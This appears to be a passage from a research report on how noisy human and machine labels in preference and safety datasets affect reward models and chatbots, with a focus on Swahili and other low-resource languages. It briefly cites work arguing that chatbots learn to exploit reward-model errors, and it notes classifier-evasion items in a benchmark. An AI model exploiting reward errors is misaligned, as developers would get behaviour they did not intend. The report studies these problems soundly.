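Collecting more data does not correct a bias that all raters share. Suppose a team unfamiliar with a topic rates the longer of two answers as if its reward were 1 higher than it is. If the shorter answer's true reward is 0.5 higher than the longer one's, the team will choose the longer answer about 62% of the time.

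### Why training can amplify reward errors

Small errors in the rewards can cause large changes in a chatbot's behaviour. Training favours answers with high rewards but penalises the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. If training fully achieved this balance, the probability of each answer would be proportional to:

original probability × exp(r / β)

Here r is the answer's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at first, but the reward model overrates one by 0.5. The overrated answer's share rises from 50% to 62% with β = 1, and to more than 99% with β = 0.1.

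Flipped labels can also leave harmful answers more common than accurate labels would. Suppose a harmful and a harmless answer start out equally likely, careful raters would prefer the harmless one 90% of the time, and β is 0.5. With accurate labels, training reduces the harmful answer's share to about 1%. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the reward gap is smaller and training reduces the share only to 11%. A lower β would make up for this, but if the developer uses one β for all languages, the chatbot may stay more willing to give harmful answers in the language with the noisiest labels.

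In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that chatbot training amplifies a reward model's errors because the chatbot learns to exploit them. Using data to which they had added label noise, they compared an ordinary reward model with one that discards suspicious labels, then trained two chatbots with each. On three tests of resistance to harmful requests, the chatbots trained with the filtering model scored about 1 to 5 percentage points higher for safety.

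These results suggest that errors in the labels affect the chatbot. They do not show how much the noise reduced safety, because the comparison did not include a chatbot trained on the unaltered labels. They also do not show whether the errors grew between the labels and the chatbot.

The filtering method could flag correct labels as errors in a language with few raters. It treats a label as suspicious when similar texts have different labels. If most of a Swahili team misreads *shoga* in the same way, the one Tanzanian rater's correct labels will look like the errors. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work poorly when noise forms a consistent pattern, although they discuss this in the context of deliberate attacks.

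### How much noise public preference datasets contain

Pan and colleagues also estimated the noise in five public datasets and found very different rates.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
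| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The estimates come from Cleanlab, a software tool that compares each label with a model's prediction and flags probable conflicts. Nobody reread the flagged samples to check whether the label or the prediction was right, so a flag could mean that the rater made a mistake, that reasonable people would disagree, or that the model could not do the task.

The figures may not even describe the same kind of label. Pan and colleagues use PKU-SafeRLHF's grades for how harmful an answer is, which a model can often predict from the answer itself. HH-RLHF, an English dataset from Anthropic, records which of two answers a rater preferred. Its training set has about 161,000 comparisons, so the 321,600 samples are probably the winning and losing answers entered separately. A mediocre answer can beat a terrible one and lose to an excellent one. A model that sees only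 the mediocre answer can't determine which happened, so many correct labels could look like noise.

The 38.97% is therefore poor evidence that raters chose the wrong answer in almost two in five comparisons. If labels were flipped at random at that rate, even a perfect reward model would match only about 61% of the recorded choices. If a model matched clearly more than that on new data, the true flip rate would have to be lower. The 1.44% for PKU-SafeRLHF is equally weak evidence that its labels are accurate, since raters and the model could make the same mistakes.

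### A loss function that corrects for random flips

Some methods change the training calculation instead of removing labels. Chowdhury and colleagues developed one such method for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO uses the chatbot's own probabilities as an implicit reward and applies the Bradley-Terry model to them. The correction also works for ordinary reward models.

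Let L be the usual loss on a pair as recorded, and L′ the loss on the same pair with the label reversed. A lower loss means that the label fits the model's prediction better. The robust loss is:

((1 − e)L − eL′) / (1 − 2e)

With 20% of labels flipped, the corrected loss is 1.33L − 0.33L′, where L is the loss on the given label and L′ is the loss on the opposite label. Suppose a pair has loss A under its correct label and loss B under the reversed one. Across many copies of that pair, the 80% labeled correctly each contribute 1.33A − 0.33B, and the 20% labeled incorrectly each contribute 1.33B − 0.33A. On average, the B terms cancel and leave exactly A, the loss that clean labels would have given.

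An older method, conservative DPO, uses the loss (1 − e)L + eL′. It stops the model from becoming too confident in any label, but its average over noisy labels does not equal the loss on clean labels. Chowdhury and colleagues report that their version withstood added noise better in tests on two English datasets, film reviews and HH-RLHF.

The correction needs the flip rate, which developers usually have to guess or tune. A single rate for a multilingual dataset would suit the largest language best. Suppose 95% of labels are English with 10% flips, and 5% are Swahili with 30%. Correcting for the average rate, 11%, would almost exactly offset the English flips but leave the Swahili labels with an effective flip rate of about 24%.

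### Flips that depend on the item

Raters are more likely to choose wrongly when answers are long, confusing or close in quality. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, December 2025) proposes FA-DPO, a method that estimates the probability that each pair's label was flipped. It predicts this probability from the answers' length, how predictable their wording is to the chatbot, and the difference between their implicit rewards. If p is the probability of the recorded choice without flipping, the method replaces it with (1 − 2eₓ)p + eₓ, where eₓ is the flip probability for pair x. When eₓ is above 50%, the method can treat the recorded label as evidence for the opposite choice.

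Xu and colleagues reversed up to 40% of the labels in two datasets and measured how often a model trained on them ranked the better answer first on unaltered test pairs. The second dataset, HH_Golden, has a larger difference in quality between the two answers than the first. These are the results for Pythia-1B, a small language model.

| Method | UltraFeedback, no added flips | 20% | 40% | HH_Golden, no added flips | 20% | 40% |
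|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% | 98.9% | 83.5% | 58.6% |
| Conservative DPO | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% | 99.2% | 82.5% | 60.9% |
| Robust DPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% | 96.8% | 87.8% | 56.8% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% | 99.6% | 98.1% | 98.8% |

Robust DPO did worse than ordinary DPO on both datasets when 40% of the labels were flipped. This does not contradict the theory, because the flips in this test were not random. A simulated noise model gave each pair a flip probability based on its features, and the researchers reversed every pair whose probability was above 0.8. Certain kinds of pairs were therefore consistently mislabeled, much as they would be if a whole team shared a misunderstanding.

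The test also favoured FA-DPO because the simulated errors depended on the kinds of features it was built to use. Xu and colleagues made the task harder by letting it use only length, but real mistakes may be unrelated to length. For example, a labeller can misread a Tanzanian word in a very short answer.

Predictability could be an especially misleading clue to label errors in low-resource languages. A chatbot trained mostly on English will assign low probability to much Swahili text, even when the raters understood it perfectly. If FA-DPO learned from the English data that low-probability text often has wrong labels, it might give too little weight to correct Swahili labels or even reverse them. Xu and colleagues did not test the method on a multilingual dataset.

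The effect of flipped labels on the chatbot's answers varied greatly between datasets. On HH_Golden, DPO's answers beat those of the model before preference training in 87% of comparisons, but in only 34% when 10% of the labels were flipped. On UltraFeedback, this win rate fell from 67% to 60% and was back at about 64% with 40% flipped. The same flip rate doesn't always cause the same loss in answer quality, so neither result can be used to predict its effect in Swahili.

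### Tests with graded preferences

Some projects ask raters how much better one answer is than another, so researchers can distinguish a slightly wrong grade from a reversed choice. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2, an English dataset with seven grades from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Their method learns how large a reward gap each grade represents. They then corrupted 25% to 100% of the training labels in two ways. Shift noise moved a label up or down by one grade, and random noise replaced it with any of the seven grades.

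The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a standard English test for reward models, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Corrupted labels | All categories | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 89.7% |
| 100% shifted by one grade | 84.6% | 85.3% |
| 25% random | 80.4% | 88.5% |
| 50% random | 75.7% | 87.8% |
| 75% random | 72.2% | 74.3% |
| 100% random | 53.2% | 48.0% |

Shifting every label by one grade had little overall effect, probably because such a shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but never into the opposite preference. This suggests that raters who are too generous or too cautious with strong grades are a minor concern, but the result doesn't apply to raters who choose the wrong answer.

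Random noise is closer to that problem, although its percentages overstate how many preferences are reversed. A random grade favours the wrong answer three times in seven, so replacing 50% of the labels reverses about 21% of the preferences. With 25% random noise, accuracy on RewardBench fell by about four points. Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance at this level matches the clean baseline, which is true on a second test, RM-Bench, but not on RewardBench.

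Safety accuracy fell by only two points when half the labels were random. The researchers suggest that safety preferences have a clearer signal than other preferences. Another reason may be that, in theory, random flips shrink the reward gaps between answers before they change the order of the answers, and this test measures only the order. Training a chatbot with such a reward model could still discourage harmful answers less strongly.

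Small differences in the table are unreliable. For example, accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 80.4% with clean labels to 88.1% when every label was shifted. This increase more likely reflects variation between training runs than a benefit of noise.

### Pooled languages in HelpSteer3-Preference

Developers often train one reward model on several languages. This can improve the model in a low-resource language when its speakers want the same things from an answer as English speakers do. But training minimises the average error over all comparisons, and mistakes in a language with few comparisons barely change that average.

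Suppose 95% of comparisons are English and 5% are Swahili. English speakers prefer a blunt refusal to an indirect one 70% of the time, and Swahili speakers only 30% of the time. In the pooled data, the blunt refusal wins 68% of comparisons, so a model with one rule for both languages would favour it in Swahili too. A large model can learn a separate rule for Swahili, but it needs enough Swahili labels to detect the difference. If 30% of the Swahili labels were flipped at random, the blunt refusal would win 42% of recorded Swahili comparisons instead of 30%, which would make the difference harder to detect.

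*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) provides evidence that labels from different sources can conflict. NVIDIA's dataset has 40,476 comparisons. Scale AI managed the raters for the general, science and coding parts, and another vendor, Translated, managed those for the multilingual part. The researchers trained the same model on different parts and tested it on two English benchmarks.

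| Training data | RM-Bench, all | RM-Bench, safety | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, science and coding | 79.9% | 90.4% | 73.7% |
| Multilingual only | 82.4% | 94.1% | 69.4% |
| Everything | 78.5% | 91.4% | 68.9% |

The reward model trained on both Scale AI's and Translated's labels scored lower overall on each benchmark than the models trained on either set alone. The researchers attribute this to different preferences about style. When choosing between a good short answer and a bad short one, both single-set models were correct about 85% of the time. When the bad answer was long, accuracy fell to 60% for the model trained on Scale AI's labels but only to 78% for the one trained on Translated's.

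The cause could be the vendor, the language or the questions. Translated's raters also gave more cautious grades, often near a tie, whereas Scale AI's raters more often called one answer clearly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that vendor training or easier multilingual questions may explain this difference. The coding questions came from the same source as the multilingual ones but received strong grades, as in Scale AI's pattern, so the source of the questions alone does not explain it.

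The high agreement figures do not show how reliable the multilingual labels are. Quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.857 for the multilingual part and about 0.89 for the other parts. Before calculating it, the researchers kept only the three most similar of the three to five labels for each comparison, and dropped the comparison if even those three differed too much. A rough calculation from the published spread of grades suggests that this filter alone would keep kappa above 0.5.

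The dataset is large but provides little evidence about safety labels in low-resource languages. Its multilingual part has 8,063 comparisons in 13 widely used languages, none of them African. Chinese accounts for 30.2% of these comparisons and Indonesian for 2.1%, or about 170. The developers removed potentially unsafe prompts and answers before rating began. Raters also had to explain each choice in English, which would exclude many fluent speakers of other languages.

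### Translated preferences in M-RewardBench

Translating text while keeping its labels the same can show how much a reward model depends on language. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) used Google Translate to translate about 2,870 comparisons from the English RewardBench into 23 languages. They had people evaluate the translations and removed prompts with several errors or ideas specific to English. They kept the English preference as the correct answer in every language.

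The ten best models were on average about 6 points less accurate on safety comparisons in other languages than in English. Results varied widely by model. GPT-4 Turbo lost 3 points and Tülu 2 13B lost 11, while Llama 3 70B gained 3. These figures are also averages across languages, so they could conceal a serious weakness in one of them.

Overall accuracy, which combines safety with chat and reasoning, shows how uneven the languages can be:

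| Model | French | Indonesian | Hindi | Persian | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.2% | 83.9% | 83.2% | 81.9% | 82.4% |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | 76.9% | 78.3% | 72.9% | 74.2% | 64.0% |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | 74.4% | 72.2% | 60.9% | 64.4% | 70.3% |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | 72.2% | 72.2% | 59.4% | 57.5% | 59.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo varied by about three points across these languages, while Tülu 2 varied by almost 15. One model did worst in Hebrew and another in Hindi. Since the comparisons and their labels are the same for every model, noise in the test labels is unlikely to explain this pattern. Gureja and colleagues found that better translations raised accuracy and that models did better in high-resource languages.

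The test scores reward models against English judgments, so it cannot show whether they match local preferences. If Hindi speakers would reverse an English preference because the translated answer sounds rude, a model would lose a point for agreeing with them and gain one for ignoring tone and copying the English judgment. This matters less for safety comparisons where one answer gives dangerous instructions than for those that depend on politeness.

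Newer models have nearly closed the gap on this benchmark. *MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) reports that its 14-billion-parameter model scored 89.2% on M-RewardBench and 90.8% on the English original. But it scored only 74.1% on IndoPref, a separate Indonesian preference test. IndoPref's comparisons may be harder or its labels noisier, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that does well on translated preferences will do well in Indonesian generally.

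On RTP-LX, the multilingual toxicity test described earlier, MR3 had an average F1 score of 90.2 across 27 languages, compared with 78.4 for the model it was built on. The developers trained MR3 on data in 72 languages, but kept only examples for which a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the recorded answer in all three combinations of prompt and reasoning language they tried. This filter removes many wrong labels but, like the machine checks on guard-model data, could also remove correct ones.

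None of these studies varies the amount of noise in preference labels for a low-resource language. The claim that unreliable outsourced labels worsen reward models in Swahili or Hausa therefore rests on theory and experiments with English data. The mathematics of random label flips is the same in any language, but applying it to Swahili would require a flip rate, which none of these datasets provides.

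## Which remedies have been tested

Meta has published agreement figures for ratings of chatbot answers in Swahili, although the ratings are not about safety. In *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), raters graded 6,423 pairs of answers in 47 language varieties, scoring each answer from 1 to 5 on one of four qualities: fluency, tone, localised tone (whether it suits local manners and idiom) or localised factuality (whether it gets local facts right). The project combined screening, local experts and detailed written rubrics, which are all commonly proposed ways to improve labels.

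### Screening, experts and rubrics in MENLO

A vendor supplied three raters per language and checked their identity, location and fluency. Meta also hired one expert in each of 43 languages after a 30-minute interview. Both groups took practice tests with a pass mark of 80%. The tests used English examples, so they checked whether a Swahili rater understood the guidelines but not whether the rater understood Swahili. During the project, experts had two or three live sessions a week for asking questions, and vendor raters had one. The experts also graded some answers in their own language, so Meta could check the vendor's work against grades that did not depend on translation from English.

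The rubrics list concrete checks for each quality. For localised factuality, an answer gets a 1 if it invents facts or explains basic local customs to local people, and a 5 if it is accurate, specific and complete.

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.85 for Kenyan Swahili, 0.80 for German, and between 0.79 and 0.85 for every language in the published breakdown. Vendor raters with this much support were at least as consistent in Swahili as in German.

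However, these alphas can be high even when raters often choose different grades. When Meta tested AI models as judges of the same answers, the small model Qwen3-4B had an alpha of 0.81 against the human ratings but chose the same grade only 35% of the time. Among the human raters, 20% of paired ratings differed by two grades or more. Given the published spread of ratings, that much disagreement should limit the usual alpha for numerical scales to about 0.72, well below the reported average of 0.84. MENLO may have used a different version of alpha, which could explain the gap. Either way, its alphas are not comparable with those of about 0.5 for harm labels in ALTO.

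Meta's evidence that its methods improved agreement comes from a pilot on localised tone in five languages that the researchers spoke. After disappointing results, they revised the prompts, the guidelines and the rating tool. The table shows how often two ratings of the same answer were within one grade of each other.

| Language | Pilot | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 75% | 84% |
| German | 74% | 92% |
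| Hindi | 74% | 92% |
| Italian | 79% | 71% |
| Russian | 71% | 79% |
| Average | 75% | 84% |

Ratings often fall within one grade of each other by chance. Two random ratings would be that close about 65% of the time if 35% of ratings were 5, 30% were 4, 20% were 3, 10% were 2 and 5% were 1, which roughly fits the published average and spread. After correcting for chance in the same way as kappa, the average would rise substantially, from about 0.30 to 0.55. The fall in Italian may be partly noise, since the pilot had only about 40 localised-tone prompts per language.

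The pilot does not show how much the rubric contributed, because the prompts and the tool changed too. Clearer prompts alone could raise agreement. To isolate the rubric's effect, Meta would have had to randomly assign raters to the old or new guidelines and have both groups grade the same answers.

Meta compared how eight AI models graded answers with and without the rubric. The rubric raised their macro-F1 by an average of 4.3 points when they graded one answer at a time, but by only about one point when they graded two side by side, where three of the eight did slightly worse with it. Showing both answers at once helped more than the rubric did, by 6 to 12 points. Meta's new tool also showed human raters answers in pairs, so the layout may account for some of the raters' improvement.

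Raters who agree on language quality may not agree on harm. One of MENLO's published examples is a question in Danish about how to read tiny writing on one's wrist during an exam. The answer that refused to help with cheating got a 2, and the answer with tips for doing it discreetly got a 4. Those grades may be fair for tone, since the guidelines credit answers that do not preach, but a rater asked about harm might well reverse them. MENLO's raters also read fluent text written by chatbots, whereas hate-speech raters have to interpret slang, sarcasm and coded insults from strangers.

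### Estimating each rater's error rates

Statistical correction is meant to produce better labels from the votes a project already has. The best-known method is Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, which gives each rater a separate set of error rates, whereas the robust losses for reward models assume one flip rate for the whole dataset.

Let πⱼ be the share of posts whose true label is j, and let θᵣ(j, k) be the probability that rater r writes k when the true label is j. If raters make their errors independently, the probability that a post's true label is j, given everyone's votes, is proportional to:

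πⱼ × θ₁(j, vote 1) × θ₂(j, vote 2) × θ₃(j, vote 3)

Suppose 10% of posts are harmful. Rater A flags 90% of harmful posts and 2% of safe ones, while B and C are hurried and flag 50% and 5%. A calls a post harmful and the other two call it safe. For "harmful", the product is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0225. For "safe", it is 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0162. The post therefore has a 58% chance of being harmful, although a majority vote would label it safe.

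In practice, nobody knows the error rates in advance. The usual procedure starts from the majority labels, uses them to estimate each rater's error rates, recalculates the probability of each label from those rates, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

A simplified case shows why this can work without any correct answers. Suppose each rater has a single error rate, e, for both labels. If raters A and B agree on a share P of posts, then:

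2P − 1 = (1 − 2e_A)(1 − 2e_B)

Three raters provide three such equations. If A and B agree on 74% of posts, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the third gives (1 − 2e_A)² = 0.64, so A's error rate is 10%. The same calculation gives 20% for B and 30% for C. A project with only two raters has one equation for two unknown error rates, so it needs gold items or other outside information.

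The method fails when raters make the same errors. Suppose two Kenyan raters misread the same 30% of a set of Tanzanian posts in the same way, while a Tanzanian rater reads all of them correctly. The Kenyans agree with each other on every post, and each agrees with the Tanzanian on 70%. The same equations would estimate an error rate of zero for the Kenyans and 30% for the Tanzanian. The correction would then give the Tanzanian's votes less weight, including on the posts that only the Tanzanian read correctly.

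Gold answers from an independent Tanzanian speaker could reveal the problem, as long as the project estimates error rates separately for Tanzanian posts instead of pooling all Swahili posts.

### Keeping disagreement in the data

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that every post has one true label. When raters disagree about values, a project can instead keep all the votes and train the classifier to predict how they divide. If a share t of raters flag a post and the classifier gives it a probability q, the usual loss is:

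−t ln(q) − (1 − t) ln(1 − q)

This loss is lowest when q equals t. A post with two out of three votes for "harmful" has a target of 0.67, whereas a majority vote would set it at 1.

This approach preserves information that a client may need later. Suppose 40% of raters consider a post mocking religious leaders hateful. A platform that removes posts scoring above 0.5 would leave it up, while a children's service could remove it using the same classifier with a lower cut-off. Anyone who later reviews the disagreements can also see the Tanzanian rater's vote.

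One drawback of this remedy is that it counts a careless click as much as a considered opinion. Small panels also measure opinion badly, even when their members are chosen at random, which a vendor's are not. If exactly half of a community would flag a post, three randomly chosen members will be unanimous a quarter of the time.

Error-rate estimates suit factual questions, such as whether a word refers to an ethnic group, while vote shares suit questions of judgment, such as whether a joke about that group goes too far. Neither method works if the vendor delivers only the merged label, and delivering each vote with an anonymous rater number costs almost nothing. Rewriting the guidelines locally is a separate remedy because it changes the question that raters answer.

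### Choosing models with a human panel in RabakBench

A more drastic remedy is to have AI models assign the labels. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) did this for RabakBench, a safety test based on Singlish, the Singaporean creole that mixes English with Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. Six human experts first labeled 50 Singlish items in six harm categories, and then six candidate models labeled the same items.

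The selection method leaves out one expert at a time and compares how well that expert and the model each match the remaining five. The model scores a point on an item if it beats or ties with the expert. When all the experts agree on an obvious item, a model that gives the same answer therefore scores a point against each of them.

The researchers selected Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose Cohen's kappas with the experts' consensus were 0.72, 0.69 and 0.68, respectively. This agreement is higher than in many comparisons between human raters of hate speech. The three models then labeled all 1,341 Singlish examples by majority vote.

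Fifty items are too few to establish a model's reliability. If "harmful" and "safe" were equally common and each item provided one decision, the 95% confidence interval around a kappa of 0.70 would run from about 0.5 to 0.9. The six categories provide more decisions per item, but a rare category such as self-harm may have only a handful of positive cases. If the kappas come from the same 50 items that the researchers used to select the models, they will also be somewhat too high, because some of the selected models will have scored well partly by chance.

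The team translated the examples into Chinese, Malay and Tamil and reused the Singlish labels. Language experts rated a sample of the translations, and the Chinese and Malay ones came within 0.2 points of human-verified translations on a five-point scale. The experts checked the wording, not whether Malay or Tamil speakers would assign the same harm labels, so the panel's evidence about the models as labellers covers only Singlish.

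### Ten raters against five models in BabelSafe

*BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used far more people to check machine labels. The benchmark has 51,000 items in 13 language settings, with rules drawn from AI laws and official guidance in each language. Five models judged whether each item broke a given rule, and the researchers kept an item only if at least four of them agreed.

They then sampled 80 items per language setting and recruited ten raters for each item through Prolific at $12 an hour. Raters saw the rule along with the item. The table shows how often an individual rater's answer matched the machine label.

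| Type of item | Match with the machine label |
|---|---|
| Simple requests | 88.1% |
| Requests disguised as professional or official ones | 82.8% |
| Requests with text added to fool a safety classifier | 82.8% |
| Chatbot responses | 72.6% |
| Average | 81.6% |

These are raw percentages. If half of the sampled responses were unsafe, a coin flip would match 50% of the labels, and 72.6% would give a kappa of only about 0.45. The responses were deliberately borderline, which probably explains much of the lower score.

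Combining the ten raters' votes raised agreement with the machine labels on responses to 82.7%. If each rater had independently had a 72.6% chance of matching the label on every item, the majority would have matched it on about 89%. The shortfall suggests that people and models systematically disagreed on some items. On about 45 of the 260 sampled responses, the raters either favoured the opposite label or split five to five. Zhao and colleagues do not show who was right in those cases, and since the raters needed no expertise, the machine labels may sometimes have been better.

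The filter also makes the models look better in the comparison. It discarded items on which the models disagreed, so the 81.6% does not apply to everything they might have to label. It also cannot remove items that all five models mislabel in the same way. None of the 13 settings involves a low-resource language, so the comparison does not test the risk of such shared errors in Hausa or Igbo.

### Labels that change after translation

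*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, October 2026) includes a direct test of machine labels in low-resource languages. GPT-4o judged whether chatbot answers were harmful, then judged them again with the same instructions after they were machine-translated into English. Some answers came from an experiment with translated user requests, and others from one in which the chatbot had to answer an English request in a particular language.

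| Answers | Number | Harmful before translation | Harmful after | Safe to harmful | Harmful to safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo, translated request | 163 | 46.6% | 57.1% | 31 | 14 |
| Swahili, translated request | 148 | 51.4% | 58.8% | 18 | 7 |
| Igbo, required answer language | 169 | 47.9% | 57.4% | 20 | 4 |
| Swahili, required answer language | 171 | 49.7% | 49.1% | 8 | 9 |

The labels were less stable than the percentages show. In the first row, 45 of the 163 labels (28%) changed, but the harmful share rose by only about 10 points because many changes offset one another. Swahili labels were more stable, and the shift towards "harmful" disappeared in the second experiment.

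GPT-4o may have missed harmful details in Igbo that it recognised in English. Alternatively, the translation software may have turned a confused Igbo answer into clear English instructions, which would make the original label better. A native Igbo speaker could tell which happened, but the study's human checks covered only English, Chinese and Hindi, where one person per language agreed with GPT-4o on 78% to 85% of answers.

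Many of the label changes after translation probably involved mild cases. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. When only scores of 4 or more counted, the labels before and after translation agreed on about 90% to 95% of answers.

Using other software did not resolve the disagreements between labels. When Microsoft's translator was added as a second way to translate answers into English, all three labels agreed for only 60% of the Igbo answers to translated requests. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which read answers in the original languages, agreed with GPT-4o on 80% of Igbo and 86% of Swahili answers. When the two differed, Gemini usually labeled the answer safe. A developer could therefore change the apparent harm rate in Igbo by switching judges or translating the answers first.

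### Government tests in Kiswahili, Telugu and Hindi

Government institutes have compared machine and human judgements more widely. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, reports a joint test of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The test covered nine languages and about 1,500 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Two models judged the agents' behaviour, and people from participating countries reviewed the judgements in their own languages.

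The gap between models and people was widest in Telugu and Kiswahili (Swahili), followed by Hindi. The available percentages are second-hand, from a summary on the website OwnYourAI. It gives discrepancy rates for the two judges of 41% and 38% in Telugu, 36% and 33% in Kiswahili, and 28% and 24% in Hindi, compared with 25% and 16% in English. For one of the judges, Hindi was level with Japanese and Mandarin, so only the Telugu and Kiswahili results clearly stand out.

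The gaps could reflect more than how well the judges understood each language. The organisers translated the tasks from English and machine-translated the judges' instructions. In UbuntuGuard, most models were worse at judging African-language dialogues when the policies were translated, and translation could have had the same effect here. Human reviewers may also have been stricter in some countries than in others.

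An earlier exercise by the same network, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), produced a different ranking. It covered ten languages, including Kiswahili, and more than 6,000 translated prompts. A model judge and human experts differed most in Japanese and Telugu, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Japanese is a high-resource language, so developers cannot assume that a model judge will be reliable in every language with plenty of text.

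### Cost, coverage and error

The table compares the remedies. The hours are rough estimates that assume two minutes per MENLO rating and one minute per shorter judgement in the other projects.

| Remedy | Main cost | Languages tested | Evidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, experts and rubrics (Whitehouse and colleagues) | About 2,700 hours of rating, plus experts and training | 47 varieties, including Kenyan Swahili | Near-agreement rose 9 points in a pilot, but on language quality |
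| Dawid-Skene correction | Little beyond three or more independent votes per post | None in the projects above | Corrects independent errors in theory, but can favour a shared one |
| Keeping every vote | Very little | None in the projects above | Preserves real disagreement and careless errors alike |
| Models chosen by experts (Chua and colleagues) | About 5 expert hours, plus model fees | Singlish, with labels copied to three languages | Kappa of 0.68 to 0.72 on 50 items |
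| Agreement among five models (Zhao and colleagues) | About 170 rater hours for checking, plus model fees | 13 settings, none low-resource | Individual raters matched 81.6% of labels |
| Translation into English before judging (Nawal and colleagues) | Translation and model fees | Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole | 5% to 28% of labels changed, with no native speaker to say which were right |

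Human labelling is expensive mainly because of volume. If each judgement took one minute, having three raters label each of BabelSafe's 51,000 items would take 2,550 hours and cost about $31,000 at $12 an hour. On the same assumptions, the human check that Zhao and colleagues ran would cost about $2,100. These estimates exclude recruitment, which may be the hardest part in a language with few available raters. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites the difficulty and cost of finding multilingual annotators as the reason for using model judges across languages.

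### The case for and against replacing raters

The strongest practical argument for machine labels is that human labels in these languages are often poor or missing. A model with a kappa of 0.7 against a good panel may well be better than a hurried vendor team that doesn't know the dialect. Human raters can also lose pay for disagreeing with a checker, which gives them a reason to conform that models don't have. Using models spares people from reading thousands of abusive posts. When a client changes a rule, a model can relabel the whole dataset in a day, whereas a vendor would have to retrain its raters and start again. The best models of late 2026 are also newer than those tested and may make fewer mistakes.

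The main argument against replacing human raters with models is that models seem least dependable in some of the languages where raters are hardest to find. Three models from different companies may also share a gap in their knowledge of Tanzanian Swahili, just as three Kenyan raters might, and a test set they labelled would not reveal that gap.

MENLO shows that a developer who relies on a model judge can greatly overestimate an improvement. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a chatbot using a model judge as the reward model, then compared it with the original in ten languages. Human raters scored the new answers 0.36 points higher on the five-point scale, while a separately trained model judge scored them 0.86 points higher. The new version lost to the original in only 10% of comparisons when the model judged them, but in 35% when people did.

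Human labels also seem to improve model judges. In Kenyan Swahili, a small judge model's preferences matched human preferences 56% of the time before training and 72% after training on labels from all the languages. Training on English labels alone left the figure at 56%. The test had only 39 Swahili pairs, so the gain is just six more matches, but it suggests that a developer who stops collecting Swahili labels may no longer be able to improve the judge.

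The evidence is stronger for using models alongside raters than for replacing raters with models. A model could label most posts while native speakers from the relevant regions check a sample. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist item on whether people evaluated at least part of the data in each language, which fits the audit's recommendation to report by language.

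Such a check can be small if it only measures how often the model and native speakers disagree. With 200 random posts, the margin of error around a disagreement rate of 36% is about 7 percentage points. Finding the harmful posts the model missed takes much more work. If a model made the same errors as the raters in the earlier example of 10,000 posts, a native speaker who checked 200 of the posts it labelled safe would find only about three of the 150 harmful posts it had missed.
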